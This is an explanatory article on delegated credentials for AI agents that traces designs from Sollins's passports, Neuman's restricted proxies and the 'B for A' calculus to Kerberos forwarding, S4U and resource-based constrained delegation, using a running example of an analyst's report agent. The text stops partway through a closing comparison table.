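# Delegated credentials for AI agents and what grid computing and Kerberos delegation teach about them

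## What is a delegated credential, and what must it get right?

A delegated credential is a ticket, certificate or token that lets its holder act for someone else, usually within limits, without holding that person's password or main key. Engineers have built such credentials since the 1980s. Kerberos, a login system for company and university networks, issues them as tickets. Grid computing, which joined the machines of many research institutes from the 1990s on, used short-lived proxy certificates. OAuth, the standard that apps use to access a person's online accounts, uses tokens. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, raise the same problem of delegating access, because people want them to work unattended and to hand parts of the work to other agents.

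Suppose an analyst, Nadia, asks an AI agent on Thursday evening to prepare a sales report by Friday noon, then boards a long flight. The agent has to read spreadsheets in her company's file store. It also has to call an outside firm's charting agent, which needs one of the spreadsheets. Nadia's account gives access to the whole store, including payroll, and she can't approve anything during the flight. What should she give the agent before she leaves?

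### Password, impersonation or delegation

Nadia could leave the agent her password. AARC's *Guidelines for credential delegation* (2017), from an EU-funded project on access to research networks, describe this as the oldest form of delegation and reject it as unsafe in a distributed system. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems. The agent has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and Nadia can't limit that access to one folder or one night. She can't cut the agent off without changing the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. A break-in at any of those programs exposes the password and all the data it protects.

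*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) forbids apps to collect the user's password. The ban covers even honest apps, because collecting the password gives it more places to leak from and trains people to type it where they shouldn't. The practice also works badly with two-factor login, so Nadia's agent would get stuck waiting for a code sent to a phone in flight mode.

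Nadia's company could instead issue the agent a credential that names only her, which is called impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* defines the term in the standard. A impersonates B when A has all of B's rights within some defined context and the receiving service cannot tell the two apart. The context can be as narrow as the sales folder for one hour, so impersonation can be a large improvement on the password. However, the store's log won't show whether Nadia or the agent acted. If the agent opens a confidential spreadsheet at three in the morning and it later turns up at a competitor, the log will show that Nadia opened it, even if she was on a flight over the Atlantic at the time.

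With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential shows that the agent acts for Nadia. Jones and colleagues call a token that carries both identities a "composite token". *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an unratified Decentralized Identity Foundation pre-draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, adds that Nadia must be able to revoke this grant separately from any other she makes. Its counterexample is a night club that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. A member who tells a friend her code cannot later shut the friend out without changing the code for herself too, and the club cannot tell which of them came in.

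Not everyone uses these terms as defined above. AARC uses "credential delegation" for something that, according to its own guidelines, others call impersonation, and it includes both Kerberos tickets and grid certificates in that category. In a product manual, "delegation" may therefore mean either impersonation or acting for another while remaining identifiable as oneself. Here it always means the latter.

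*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) asks for slightly more in the case of AI agents. A third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for what it is trying to do.

### Principals, tokens and hops

Nadia, the two agents and the file store are all principals, meaning people, services or programs that a system can identify and grant rights to. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal the "unit of accountability". That description fits an agent poorly. Bucci and colleagues argue that a program that exists for a few seconds can never be responsible, and that responsibility has to fall on whoever set the task or perhaps on the providers of the model and tools. Giving an agent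 its own identity is still useful in Nadia's case, if only to separate its actions from hers.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that principal may do. When the report agent connects, the file store authenticates it as the report agent working for Nadia, then authorizes or refuses its request to read the March spreadsheet. The store is the relying party, the service that receives a credential and decides whether to allow the action. NIST's *Glossary*, the US standards institute's digital-identity vocabulary, defines both "authentication" and "relying party" in terms of an individual with an account and has no entry for a program that acts on an individual's behalf.

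If the agent's credential is a bearer token and ends up in a debugging log, anyone who reads the log can use it, because the store checks only the token. A sender-constrained token works only for a sender who can also prove knowledge of a secret key, and Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend such tokens as a defence against theft and leaks. This defence fails if the agent also reveals its key. Bucci and colleagues doubt that a language model can keep a secret from someone who asks cleverly enough. They report one proposal in which a separate program, with no AI in it, holds the keys and uses them on the agent's behalf, so the model doesn't have to keep them secret.

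One passing of authority from a principal to the next is a hop, and the sequence of principals, starting with the user, is the delegation chain. Nadia's chain runs from her to the report agent to the chart agent, so it has two hops. Attenuation means narrowing the rights at a hop so that they can never grow. Write R₀ for Nadia's own rights, R₁ for those she passes to the report agent and R₂ for those it passes to the chart agent. A sound chain then satisfies

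R₂ ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₀.

Nadia can read and write everything in the store, the report agent can read the sales folder until Friday noon, and the chart agent can read one spreadsheet for an hour. Before the store opens the file for the chart agent, it has to check both delegations. If the spreadsheet later leaks, Nadia, who may never have heard of the chart firm, holds whoever runs the report agent responsible, and they in turn hold the chart firm responsible.

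### Signatures and certificates

The file store must check a grant that Nadia made before she left, and public-key cryptography offers one way to do this. Nadia has two related keys, a private key that she keeps to herself and a public key that anyone may know. She uses the private key to compute a digital signature over a statement, such as one that the holder of the report agent's key may read the sales folder until Friday noon. Anyone with her public key can confirm that the signature came from her private key and that the statement has not changed since. A signature does not hide the statement, and NIST points out that it also does not protect against replay, in which an eavesdropper copies a signed message and sends it again.

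The store must also check that the public key is Nadia's. It can do this with a public-key certificate, a document that ties her name to her key and is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation the store already trusts. Delegation can extend this into a chain, in which Nadia signs a grant to the report agent's key, the report agent signs a narrower grant to the chart agent's key, and the store follows the signatures back to the certificate authority. A method that needs less computation replaces the key pair with one symmetric key that both sides share. Either side can then produce the check value, so the value cannot prove to an outsider which of them did.

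Bucci and colleagues compare certificates with opaque tokens, which are random strings that stand for an authorization. With certificates, the report agent can make a narrower grant at midnight without contacting anyone, but the store has to verify every signature in the chain. An opaque token is quick to check, but the agent has to go through some kind of exchange service to get a narrower or separately revocable one. This choice accounts for much of the difference between the older designs.

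### The confused deputy

A program can hold valid credentials, run exactly as written, and still do damage for someone who had no right to cause it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) told the "nearly true" story that gave this failure its name. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler recorded statistics on which language features people used in a SYSX file, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote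 the billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious patches all fail. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse names in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to files there, and the directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code. Blocking the billing file by name leaves the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct until somebody added the licence, and foreseeing the problem would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

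Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its invoker and its licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and at one point the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may have access to the object it names. A user who wants debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system used capabilities throughout, so the paper is partly advocacy for a product, though its diagnosis doesn't depend on accepting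 capabilities as the remedy.

Nadia's chart agent is in the same position as the compiler. It serves many customers and has its own right to write to the storage where its firm keeps invoices. If a request names an invoice file as the place to save a chart, and the agent saves it under its own authority, the firm loses the invoice. Delegation alone does not prevent this, because the holder of a credential for a whole folder must still specify the file separately. Bucci and colleagues therefore want the holder to narrow the credential to that one file before using it.

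The more familiar protection is the principle of least privilege, also from the 1970s, under which each user and program should have only the permissions its job requires. Tymshare's compiler needed to write one file in SYSX but had a licence to write all of them, so the principle would have protected the billing records. It would not have protected the statistics file, because the compiler did need to write to that file and a user could have named it too.

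It is hard to say in advance what an AI agent's job requires, because a language model works out its steps as it goes, whereas the author of a conventional program fixes them beforehand. Nadia can grant too much at the start, or she can make the agent ask for each permission, which won't work while she is on a flight. Bucci and colleagues expect constant asking to fail even when the user can answer, because people will click OK without thinking, then tire of the interruptions and grant the agent nearly everything.

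### Seven tests for a design

Marc Stiegler, a researcher at HP Labs, listed what people rely on when they share things in the physical world. *Rich Sharing and Personal Channels* (2012) illustrates the list with a story from Alan Karp, who has written about Stiegler's work. Stiegler needed his car parked in Karp's garage in an emergency. Karp couldn't do it, so he asked a neighbour and told the neighbour to get the garage key from Karp's son. Nobody finds this strange, but the same request would sound ridiculous if the car were a file and the garage were a computer account.

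The current list has seven aspects, which Bucci and colleagues propose as requirements for any delegation technology.

| Aspect | What the design must allow | In Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Delegating without undue delay | The report agent brings in the chart agent at midnight, with no administrator awake |
| Attenuated | Sharing only part of one's permissions | The chart agent gets one spreadsheet and no more |
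| Chained | Delegating a permission that one holds by delegation | The report agent can authorize the chart agent |
| Composable | Using delegations from different sources in one request | The chart agent combines Nadia's spreadsheet with a colleague's price list |
| Revocable | Withdrawing a delegated permission, network failures aside | Nadia lands, cancels the grant and keeps her own access |
| Accountable | Assigning a responsible party for each delegation | The leak leads back through the report agent to the chart firm |
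| Cross-organisation | Delegating between organisations that neither trust each other nor share information | The store serves the chart firm's agent, which has no account there |

A shared password does well on speed and passes along a chain all too easily, but it fails on attenuation, revocation and accountability. A tightly limited impersonation credential fixes attenuation and perhaps revocation, but it doesn't improve accountability.

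Stiegler's own list had six entries. In *Delegation technologies*, a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2026) wrote that Stiegler "forgot about revocation". Matt Rice objected that revocation is only attenuation to nothing. Karp replied that the mechanisms are different, and that he could think of no system that narrows a permission after granting it. The 2012 account partly supports Rice, since it treats separate revocability as part of attenuated access. Karp's distinction is still more useful for judging designs, because a credential can be very narrow when issued but impossible to cancel later. Karp also insists that revoking one grant must cancel every grant further down the chain.

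The meaning of accountability has changed. In *Rich Sharing and Personal Channels*, the original owner must be able to track use along the whole chain, while Bucci and colleagues require only that each delegator can hold the next party responsible. A design can meet the newer standard even if Nadia can't find out by herself who opened her spreadsheet.

The chained aspect is the most open to dispute. AARC treats unauthorized onward delegation as a risk and lists a block on onward delegation among the useful limits on a credential. Bucci and colleagues think such blocks make systems less secure, because a holder who cannot delegate will share the secret or relay the requests, and the audit trail will no longer show who acted. Their argument looks stronger for software agents, because no credential setting can stop the report agent from reading the spreadsheet itself and passing on the contents.

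## How did the first researchers propose to pass authority through several programs?

Chains like Nadia's existed before AI agents. On the networks of the 1980s, a user at a workstation could start a job on a larger machine, which queried a database, which read a file from a file server. The file server dealt only with the database, yet it had to decide whether the user had a right to the file. *Proxy-Based Authorization and Accounting for Distributed Systems* (Neuman, 1993) describes an early attempt by Paul Karger (1985), in which a server kept track of special passwords that it set up at login, and each system passed them to the next. The scheme used no encryption, so it was only as safe as the connections that carried the passwords.

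### Sollins's passports

Karen Sollins's *Cascaded Authentication* (1988) addresses how to pass authority through a chain of programs that do not completely trust one another. A user may trust a database only to look up one record, and a file server has no reason to accept the database's claim that it is acting for a user.

Sollins's credential, the passport, travels along the chain with the request. The user signs it for the first program. To call a second program, the first can add restrictions before signing the passport and passing it on, and each later program does the same. Nadia would sign a passport for the sales folder, and the report agent would limit it to one spreadsheet and sign it for the chart agent. The file store would receive a signed record of both hops.

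Neuman points out that the store has to contact the authentication server, the central service that confirms identities, to verify the chain in that record. Sollins therefore assumes that the relying party can reach a trusted server whenever a request comes in, and delegated work stops if that server is down.

### Neuman's restricted proxies

Neuman, who designed his scheme for version 5 of Kerberos, wanted a chain that the relying party could verify with less work. A program can delegate by handing over its own login credentials, but that has the same faults as sharing a password. Neuman's restricted proxy can limit who uses it and for what purpose. It consists of a certificate and a proxy key. The grantor signs the certificate, which lists the restrictions and contains a key. The proxy key is the secret that matches the key in the certificate, and the grantor sends it to the recipient over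 a protected connection.

A bearer proxy works for anyone who has its proxy key. To use one, the report agent sends the store the certificate and proves that it knows the key, usually by signing or encrypting a timestamp or a challenge from the store. The agent doesn't send the key, so an eavesdropper who copies the certificate can't use it. Despite its name, a bearer proxy is therefore closer to a modern sender-constrained token than to a bearer token, although its holder can give the key away.

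A delegate proxy lists the principals that may use it. The report agent sends the certificate and then authenticates to the store under its own identity, and the store checks that identity against the list. This is delegation in the strict sense, whereas Neuman says a bearer proxy provides "restricted impersonation".

The report agent can derive a narrower proxy from either kind without contacting Nadia. With a bearer proxy, it writes a new certificate containing further restrictions and a new key, and signs it with the old proxy key. The chart agent receives both certificates but only the new key. It can't discard the second certificate and use the first, which grants more authority, because it can't prove that it knows the old key. Grid proxy certificates later extended chains in a similar way. Macaroons, a newer kind of token, also let a holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

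With a delegate proxy, the report agent signs the new certificate under its own identity. The certificate lets the chart agent act as the report agent, but only to use Nadia's proxy. Each new certificate identifies the program that signed it, so delegate proxies, unlike bearer proxies, leave an audit trail.

Neuman describes eight kinds of restriction and says that the list is incomplete.

| Restriction | What it limits | Example |
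|---|---|---|
| Grantee | Who may use the proxy, and how many of them must act together | Only the report agent |
| For-use-by-group | Which groups may use it, and how many groups must take part | Someone from finance together with someone from audit |
| Issued-for | Which servers may accept it | The file store, but not the mail server |
| Quota | How much of a resource the holder may consume | Ten printed pages |
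| Authorized | Which objects the holder may access and, optionally, what it may do to them | Read the March spreadsheet |
| Group-membership | Which groups the holder may claim to belong to | Sales, but not payroll |
| Accept-once | How often a server accepts a proxy with a given identifier | A cheque number |
| Limit-restriction | Which servers must enforce some other restriction | A page limit that only the printer enforces |

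A server that issues a new proxy based on an old one must carry over the old restrictions. Neuman allows one exception. For example, the server may drop a restriction that applies only at the printer if it can guarantee that neither the new proxy nor any proxy derived from it will work there.

### A chain of three programs

Suppose the chart agent needs an outside map service to draw sales by region, and the map service reads the spreadsheet directly from Nadia's file store. With bearer proxies and public-key cryptography, the map service then holds three certificates.

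| Certificate | Limits it adds | Key it contains | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from Nadia to the report agent | File store only, read the sales folder, until Friday noon | K₁ | Nadia's private key |
| 2, from the report agent to the chart agent | March spreadsheet only, for one hour | K₂ | K₁ |
| 3, from the chart agent to the map service | Accept once | K₃ | K₂ |

Each certificate contains a public key, and the program that receives the proxy gets the matching private key. When the map service asks for the spreadsheet, the store takes the following steps.

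1. It checks certificate 1 with Nadia's public key and takes K₁ from it.
2. It checks certificate 2 with K₁, takes K₂ from it, and uses K₂ to check certificate 3.
3. It sends the map service a challenge and checks the answer with K₃.
4. It applies the limits in all three certificates together and confirms that Nadia herself may read the file.

The map service can then read the March spreadsheet once. But the store has received only Nadia's name and three keys, so if the spreadsheet leaks, the store's log won't identify the chart firm or the map service.

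With delegate proxies, the report agent and the chart agent sign under their own identities, and the map service authenticates under its own. The log now contains every name in the chain. But the store must be able to authenticate all three programs, two of which belong to firms it has never dealt with.

Neuman's example of a delegate chain is an electronic cheque. A customer signs a numbered cheque payable to a shop, the shop endorses it to its bank, and the shop's bank endorses it to the customer's bank. An endorsement "for deposit only" is a delegate proxy, while an unrestricted endorsement is a bearer proxy. The customer's bank pays the cheque and keeps a record of its number until it expires, so nobody can cash it twice.

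Neuman assumes that the relying party, here the store, can reliably authenticate the original grantor and interpret the restrictions. In the public-key version, the store must get Nadia's public key from a trusted source. Neuman prescribes no format for file names or operations, so the grantor and the server must agree on one. This is easy inside one company but harder when the report agent writes restrictions for a store run by someone else. In the symmetric-key version, each proxy also works at only one server unless the grantor issues it for the Kerberos service that hands out tickets.

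Revocation is the weak point of Neuman's proposal. Proxies expire, but cancelling one early requires changing the grantor's own access rights. Nadia could stop the map service only by losing her own access to the spreadsheet, which would also disable every other proxy she had issued for that file. This does not provide the separate revocation that Bucci and colleagues require.

### "B for A"

A group at Digital Equipment Corporation studied how the relying party should describe whoever makes a request. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) suggested that a server might record a request as coming from "Abadi working through a remote machine" rather than from "Abadi". *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) set out the logic in full. The logic uses four expressions, in which A can stand for Nadia and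 B for the report agent.

- *A says s* means that the store may proceed as though A had made the statement or request s.
- *B ⇒ A*, read "B speaks for A", means that whatever B says, the store may treat A as having said.
- *B|A*, read "B quoting A", is the principal behind a request when B says that A says something. B could be mistaken or lying.
- *B for A* is the principal behind the request when B quotes A and A really has delegated to B.

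If Nadia (A) declares that her agent (B) speaks for her, written B ⇒ A, she gives it all her authority. Each request from the agent counts as hers, so an access list that names only Nadia will admit it. This suits a cryptographic key, which has no interests of its own. Lampson and colleagues advise that a program hand over full authority only to a recipient it trusts as much as itself.

"B for A" is a separate principal with its own entry on the access list. Abadi and colleagues define it with an imaginary delegation server, D:

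B for A = (B ∧ D)|A

The symbol ∧ means that both principals make the same statement. Nadia delegates by declaring that whenever B quotes her, D quotes her too. Suppose the agent then sends the request r.

1. The agent says that Nadia says r, so (B|A) says r.
2. By Nadia's declaration, (D|A) says r as well.
3. B and D now both quote Nadia, so (B for A) says r.

Without the declaration, the derivation stops at the first step, and the store has only an unproved quotation. Nobody has to build the server D, and Abadi and colleagues remark that an imaginary server is perhaps better because nobody can attack it.

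In the 1992 system, the agent must also accept the delegation explicitly. When it acts as "B for A", it adds its own authority to Nadia's, and Lampson and colleagues didn't want a program to do this by accident.

Because the compound has its own entry, the store can give it fewer rights than Nadia has. A file server can refuse a workstation known to be malicious, even if the user has logged in there. It can also give the compound *more* rights than the user has. Abadi and colleagues describe files that a user may run but not read. The server may let a trusted machine read them on the user's behalf, on the assumption that the machine will only run them. This breaks the rule that R₁ ⊆ R₀, and the arrangement is then safe only if that assumption holds.

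In a longer chain, the expressions are nested, so the chart agent, C, acts as "C for (B for A)". The brackets matter in the logic because in "(C for B) for A" the chart agent need not have checked that the report agent was working for Nadia, or even that Nadia exists. The practical version of the scheme treats the two forms as the same to save computation. Abadi and colleagues found that deciding requests under fairly general rules takes exponential time, so they restricted what an access list can contain. Under the restricted rules, the store compares the requester with each entry position by position, and both must have the same length, so an entry for "report agent for Nadia" does not admit the chart agent. The list can name groups of programs and allow a group to repeat any number of times, but somebody still has to foresee the shape of the chain.

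The relying party in this design needs a suitable access list and a certificate authority it trusts. Abadi and colleagues also assume synchronized clocks, and Lampson and colleagues assume that the hardware and operating system on each machine are sound. The theory led to working software. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* includes a prototype of the restricted algorithm, and *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* describes an implementation efficient enough for a substantial number of users.

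Users limit what they delegate by adopting roles. Nadia could act as "Nadia as sales-reader" and delegate only that role's rights. Neuman criticized Digital's wider security architecture for using the same approach, because it is cumbersome to create a role for a single file or for a delegation made on the fly. His restrictions suit Nadia's case better, since the report agent finds out only at midnight which spreadsheet the chart agent needs.

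### Ending a delegation

*An architecture for practical delegation in a distributed system* (Gasser and McDermott, 1990), also from Digital, focused on how a delegation ends. Its scheme authenticates every system in the chain, so an auditor can see which ones took part in each access. A user can end the delegation at any time, such as by logging out, and an attacker who later takes over one of those systems can't continue to act in the user's name. The scheme doesn't need an online trusted server.

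The same year, Digital filed a patent on a closely related design, *Method for Delegating Authorization from One Entity to Another* (Gasser, Goldstein and colleagues, 1993). The workstation makes a new key pair for each session, and the user's smart card signs a certificate for the public key. The workstation can then use its session key to sign a further certificate for the next machine's session key. At logout it erases its private key, which makes every copy of the certificate useless to an intruder. Deleting the certificate would not help, because other machines already have copies. The relying party has to check the whole chain and find the user and each machine on its access list. If a machine fails to erase its key, the certificate still expires after about a day.

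In *A Note About the Semantics of Delegation*, Crispo and Christianson raise a different objection to this generation of designs. They imagine a company that pays a flight-booking agent, which promises a refund if the company finds a cheaper fare. If the company created the agent's delegation key, it can book an expensive flight itself, blame the agent and claim the refund. Nobody can settle the dispute from the audit log, because either side could have signed the request. Crispo and Christianson want the agent to create the key and give the company only the public half.

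Their criticism of Gasser and McDermott, Neuman, and Abadi and colleagues seems too broad. It applies to Neuman's bearer proxies, where the grantor makes the proxy key. But his delegate proxies require the recipient to authenticate as itself, and in the Digital patent the workstation makes its own session key. Abadi and colleagues considered a version where the store relies on a delegation key and never authenticates the delegate, but they preferred "B for A".

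In Lampson and colleagues' design, each delegation expires after about 30 minutes unless the sender renews it at the recipient's request. In a longer chain, renewal requests travel back towards the user and new certificates travel down. If Nadia's workstation stops renewing, the whole chain loses its authority within about half an hour, including programs she doesn't know about. This meets Karp's demand that revocation reach everyone further down the chain.

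The same mechanism would cut off Nadia's overnight report soon after she logged out. For jobs that outlast a login, *Authentication in Distributed Systems* suggests a highly available agent that takes over from the workstation and renews the credentials the user has chosen. Lampson and colleagues had not worked out the details and called the task "a tricky exercise in balancing the demands of convenience, availability, and security".

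## How does Kerberos let a service act for a user?

Neuman designed his restricted proxies for version 5 of Kerberos. The protocol also has simpler ways for a service to act for a user, and Microsoft added others in 2003 and 2012. All of them rely on the key distribution centre (KDC), a central server that issues every ticket.

Suppose Nadia's company runs a sales portal. When she opens it in her browser, the web server passes her request to an application server, which queries a database. The database should return only the figures that Nadia is allowed to see, so the query has to identify her as the user.

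### Tickets and session keys

Each user and service shares a secret key with the key distribution center (KDC), and a user's key usually comes from her password. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu et al., 2005) describes how an ordinary login works.

1. Nadia's workstation asks the KDC for a ticket-granting ticket (TGT), with which it can get tickets to other services. The KDC sends back the TGT and a temporary session key. It encrypts the session key with Nadia's secret key so that only she can read it.
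2. To open the portal, the workstation presents the TGT to the KDC and receives a service ticket for the web server, along with a new session key.
3. The workstation sends the web server this ticket and a timestamp encrypted with the new session key.
4. The web server decrypts the ticket with its own secret key. Inside it finds Nadia's name and a copy of the session key, which it uses to check the timestamp.

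The web server checks the ticket without contacting the KDC. Like Neuman's bearer proxies, the ticket is useless to an eavesdropper who doesn't have the key that goes with it. The ticket only identifies the requester, and Neuman and colleagues warn that applications should not treat it as permission to use the service. Windows KDCs add a privilege attribute certificate (PAC) to the ticket. This signed record of authorization data, such as Nadia's group memberships, helps a service decide what she may do.

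The web server can't pass Nadia's ticket to the application server, because the KDC encrypted it with the web server's key and the application server can't read it. If the web server instead logged in under its own name, the application server would see only the web server and might return figures that the web server is allowed to read but Nadia isn't, which would make the web server a confused deputy.

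Kerberos also has two kinds of ticket for jobs that outlast a login, the case that Lampson and colleagues left open. A postdated ticket can't be used until its start time, when the holder has to ask the KDC to activate it. The KDC refuses if someone has reported the ticket stolen. A renewable ticket expires after a short period, but its holder can keep exchanging it for a fresh one until a final deadline, and the KDC can check for theft reports each time. The user has to request either kind of ticket before she leaves.

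### Proxy tickets and forwarded tickets

In the original protocol, the user's workstation starts any delegation. It can hand over either a proxy ticket, which is for one particular service, or a ticket-granting ticket (TGT).

Neuman and colleagues illustrate proxy tickets with a print server that needs to fetch a user's files from a file server. The user's workstation asks the KDC for a file server ticket that the print server may use. It then sends the print server the ticket and its session key in an encrypted message. Kerberos tickets often work only from listed network addresses, so the new ticket must list the print server's address or no address. The KDC issues the ticket only if the user's TGT has the PROXIABLE flag, which clients request by default. It sets the PROXY flag on the new ticket. The file server may check for this flag and ask the print server to authenticate as itself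 too, to provide an audit trail.

A proxy ticket can't be a TGT, so the print server can use it only to reach the file server. The workstation can narrow the ticket further by adding restrictions as authorization data, which makes it one of Neuman's restricted proxies. The KDC copies restrictions into later tickets even if it doesn't recognise them, and a service must reject a ticket that contains a restriction it doesn't recognise, unless the restriction is optional. However, Neuman and colleagues report that many programs written for the previous version of the standard ignore unknown restrictions, so a user can't count on an older file server to enforce them.

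Proxy tickets are awkward because the client needs the name of the back-end server (Microsoft, *Delegation of Authentication*). Nadia's workstation would need the names of the application server and database that the portal uses. Windows clients don't request proxy tickets at all (Microsoft, *Request Flags Details*).

With a forwarded TGT, the workstation doesn't need to know what lies behind the web server. Microsoft's *Protocol Overview* gives the sequence.

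1. At login, the workstation asks for a TGT with the FORWARDABLE flag, which is off by default.
2. It presents this TGT to the KDC and gets a second one to give away, with its own session key.
3. It sends the web server the second TGT and its session key, together with the usual service ticket.
4. The web server presents the forwarded TGT to the KDC and asks for a ticket to the application server. The KDC issues the ticket in Nadia's name.
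5. The web server uses that ticket, and the application server responds as if to Nadia.

In the fourth step, the web server can use Nadia's TGT to request a ticket for any service she can log in to, not only the application server. The KDC will issue it tickets for her mail or the payroll system, just as it would for her workstation. Neuman and colleagues describe forwarding as "complete use of the client's identity". An intruder on the web server could use every TGT that users have forwarded to it.

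The damage is limited in time, because tickets obtained with a TGT expire no later than the TGT itself. If Nadia reports the theft, the KDC can put the TGT on a "hot-list" and refuse to issue more tickets for it. But the thief can keep using service tickets already obtained until they expire, since services accept tickets without checking with the KDC.

The KDC can advise the workstation which servers to trust with a TGT by setting a flag called OK-AS-DELEGATE on tickets for servers that the administrator considers suitable. Neuman and colleagues allow clients to ignore the flag, but Windows clients forward a TGT only if it is set. An administrator can also protect sensitive accounts with a no-delegation setting. Microsoft's *Request Flag Ticket-issuing Behavior* forbids the KDC to issue proxiable or forwardable tickets for users with this setting.

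These settings control who may receive which users' TGTs, but not what the recipient does with them. According to Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Kerberos Extensions*, this lack of control made delegation in Windows 2000 too risky for domain administrators, who manage the accounts on a Windows network. Once they had marked a service as trusted for delegation, it could act for a user at any other service. This is called unconstrained delegation, although strictly it is impersonation.

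### S4U2self and S4U2proxy

Windows Server 2003 introduced two extensions, called Service for User (S4U), that let the KDC limit where a service may act for users and that work even for users who never logged in with Kerberos. Brown explains in *Exploring S4U Kerberos Extensions in Windows Server 2003* that companies needed to support such users because client-side firewalls made Kerberos work poorly over the internet, so public websites had to log users in some other way.

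With S4U2self, also called protocol transition, a service gets a ticket to itself in a user's name.

1. Nadia logs in to the web server with a password form or some other method.
2. The web server authenticates to the KDC with its own TGT, gives Nadia's name and asks for a ticket to the web server on her behalf.
3. The KDC returns the ticket as if Nadia's workstation had requested it, usually with her authorization data.

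The KDC has no evidence that Nadia is present and relies on the web server to have checked. The ticket works only at the web server, which can use it to find out what Nadia may do. To act for her elsewhere, the web server needs S4U2proxy, also called constrained delegation.

1. The web server sends the KDC its own TGT, Nadia's ticket to the web server and the name of the application server. Nadia's ticket can come from her workstation or from S4U2self.
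2. The KDC checks that Nadia's ticket is genuine and forwardable, and that the web server's account lists the application server as a permitted target.
3. The KDC issues a ticket for the application server in Nadia's name and gives the web server the session key.
4. The web server presents the ticket, and the application server treats the request as Nadia's.

Microsoft notes that when a service requests a ticket in ordinary Kerberos, the ticket contains the service's own name and authorization data. With S4U, the ticket contains the user's name and authorization data instead.

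The KDC can't assume that the user's ticket is genuine. K5Wiki's *Projects/ConstrainedDelegation*, a design page by the developers of MIT's Kerberos software, notes that the web server could forge one because it knows the key that encrypts tickets addressed to it. Windows KDCs guard against this by signing the PAC with a key that only the KDC has, then checking that signature. Microsoft's November 2020 security update concerned another signature, on the ticket itself.

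On a service ticket, the forwardable flag lets the service use the ticket as evidence in an S4U2proxy request, whereas on a TGT it lets the workstation obtain a copy to give away. K5Wiki's *Projects/Services4User* says that services need special permission to get forwardable tickets from S4U2self, but not to use it. If a service has a list of permitted targets, Microsoft's *KDC Replies with Service Ticket* requires the KDC to withhold the forwardable flag from the service's S4U2self tickets unless an administrator has set the Trusted-to-Authenticate-for-Delegation flag on its account. Without that setting, the web server can act for Nadia at the application server only if she has logged in to the portal with a forwardable Kerberos ticket.

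Domain administrators maintain the list as an attribute of the web server's account in Active Directory, Microsoft's database of users and services. Nadia has no control over the delegation. Her workstation doesn't request it, and Microsoft states that the client can't detect that it will happen or has happened. A proxy ticket, by contrast, exists only if the user's machine requested it.

This is convenient for unattended work, because a service with the trusted setting can act for Nadia while she is on a flight, without a TGT or any advance request from her. But it can also act for any other user whose account allows delegation, whether or not that user wants anything done. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Implementers* compares the power of such a service to that of the KDC and advises administrators to protect it nearly as strongly. The comparison holds only for access to services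 on the delegating service's list, but that is still a great deal of power if the list includes the payroll database.

The list also does not restrict a service that receives forwarded TGTs. When a Windows service needs to act for a user, its Kerberos software first looks for a forwarded TGT and tries S4U2proxy only if it finds none. An administrator who adds a list therefore also has to stop users' machines from forwarding TGTs to that service.

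### Letting the receiving service decide

In the 2003 design, the team that ran the database had no control over which services could act for users there. Microsoft's *Kerberos constrained delegation overview* acknowledges that this team couldn't find out which services the domain administrators had allowed, even though an intruder on any of them could attack the database. The application server and the database also had to belong to the same domain, which is the set of accounts held in one KDC database.

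Windows Server 2012 added resource-based constrained delegation, in which the database's account lists the services that may act for users at the database. The database's administrator maintains this list. The application server still sends an S4U2proxy request. According to Microsoft's *Using ServicesAllowedToReceiveForwardedTicketsFrom*, the KDC first checks the application server's own list. If that doesn't allow the request, the database's KDC checks whether the application server is on the database's list. Either list can permit the request, so a database administrator can't block a service by leaving it off the database's list if a domain administrator has allowed the request on the service's own list.

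The application server and the database can now be in different domains, but delegation still fails in some cases. *Constrained delegation for Kerberos services* describes these cases in the design of FreeIPA, an open-source identity system that supports the same extensions. For example, delegation doesn't work between two separately run groups of domains if the user belongs to the database's group rather than the application server's.

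Microsoft says that with resource-based delegation, the KDC always lets a service vouch for a user who never logged in with Kerberos, even if the old trusted setting is off. The protocol specification makes an exception for a service that has its own list of targets but lacks the trusted setting. Such a service gets only non-forwardable tickets from S4U2self, and the KDC must reject a user's ticket that isn't forwardable. The exception doesn't apply to a service with no such list, and recent versions of FreeIPA give it forwardable tickets by default.

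The database's administrator can still distinguish the two kinds of login, because the KDC puts one of two standard identifiers in the authorization data. One means the user proved her identity to an authentication authority such as the KDC, and the other means a service vouched for her. An access list can refer to these identifiers, so the database could show ordinary sales figures in both cases but release salaries only to users who logged in themselves.

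The table below compares these mechanisms for the moment when the application server queries the database on Nadia's behalf.

| Mechanism | Who sets the limit | Who checks it | What the database sees |
|---|---|---|---|
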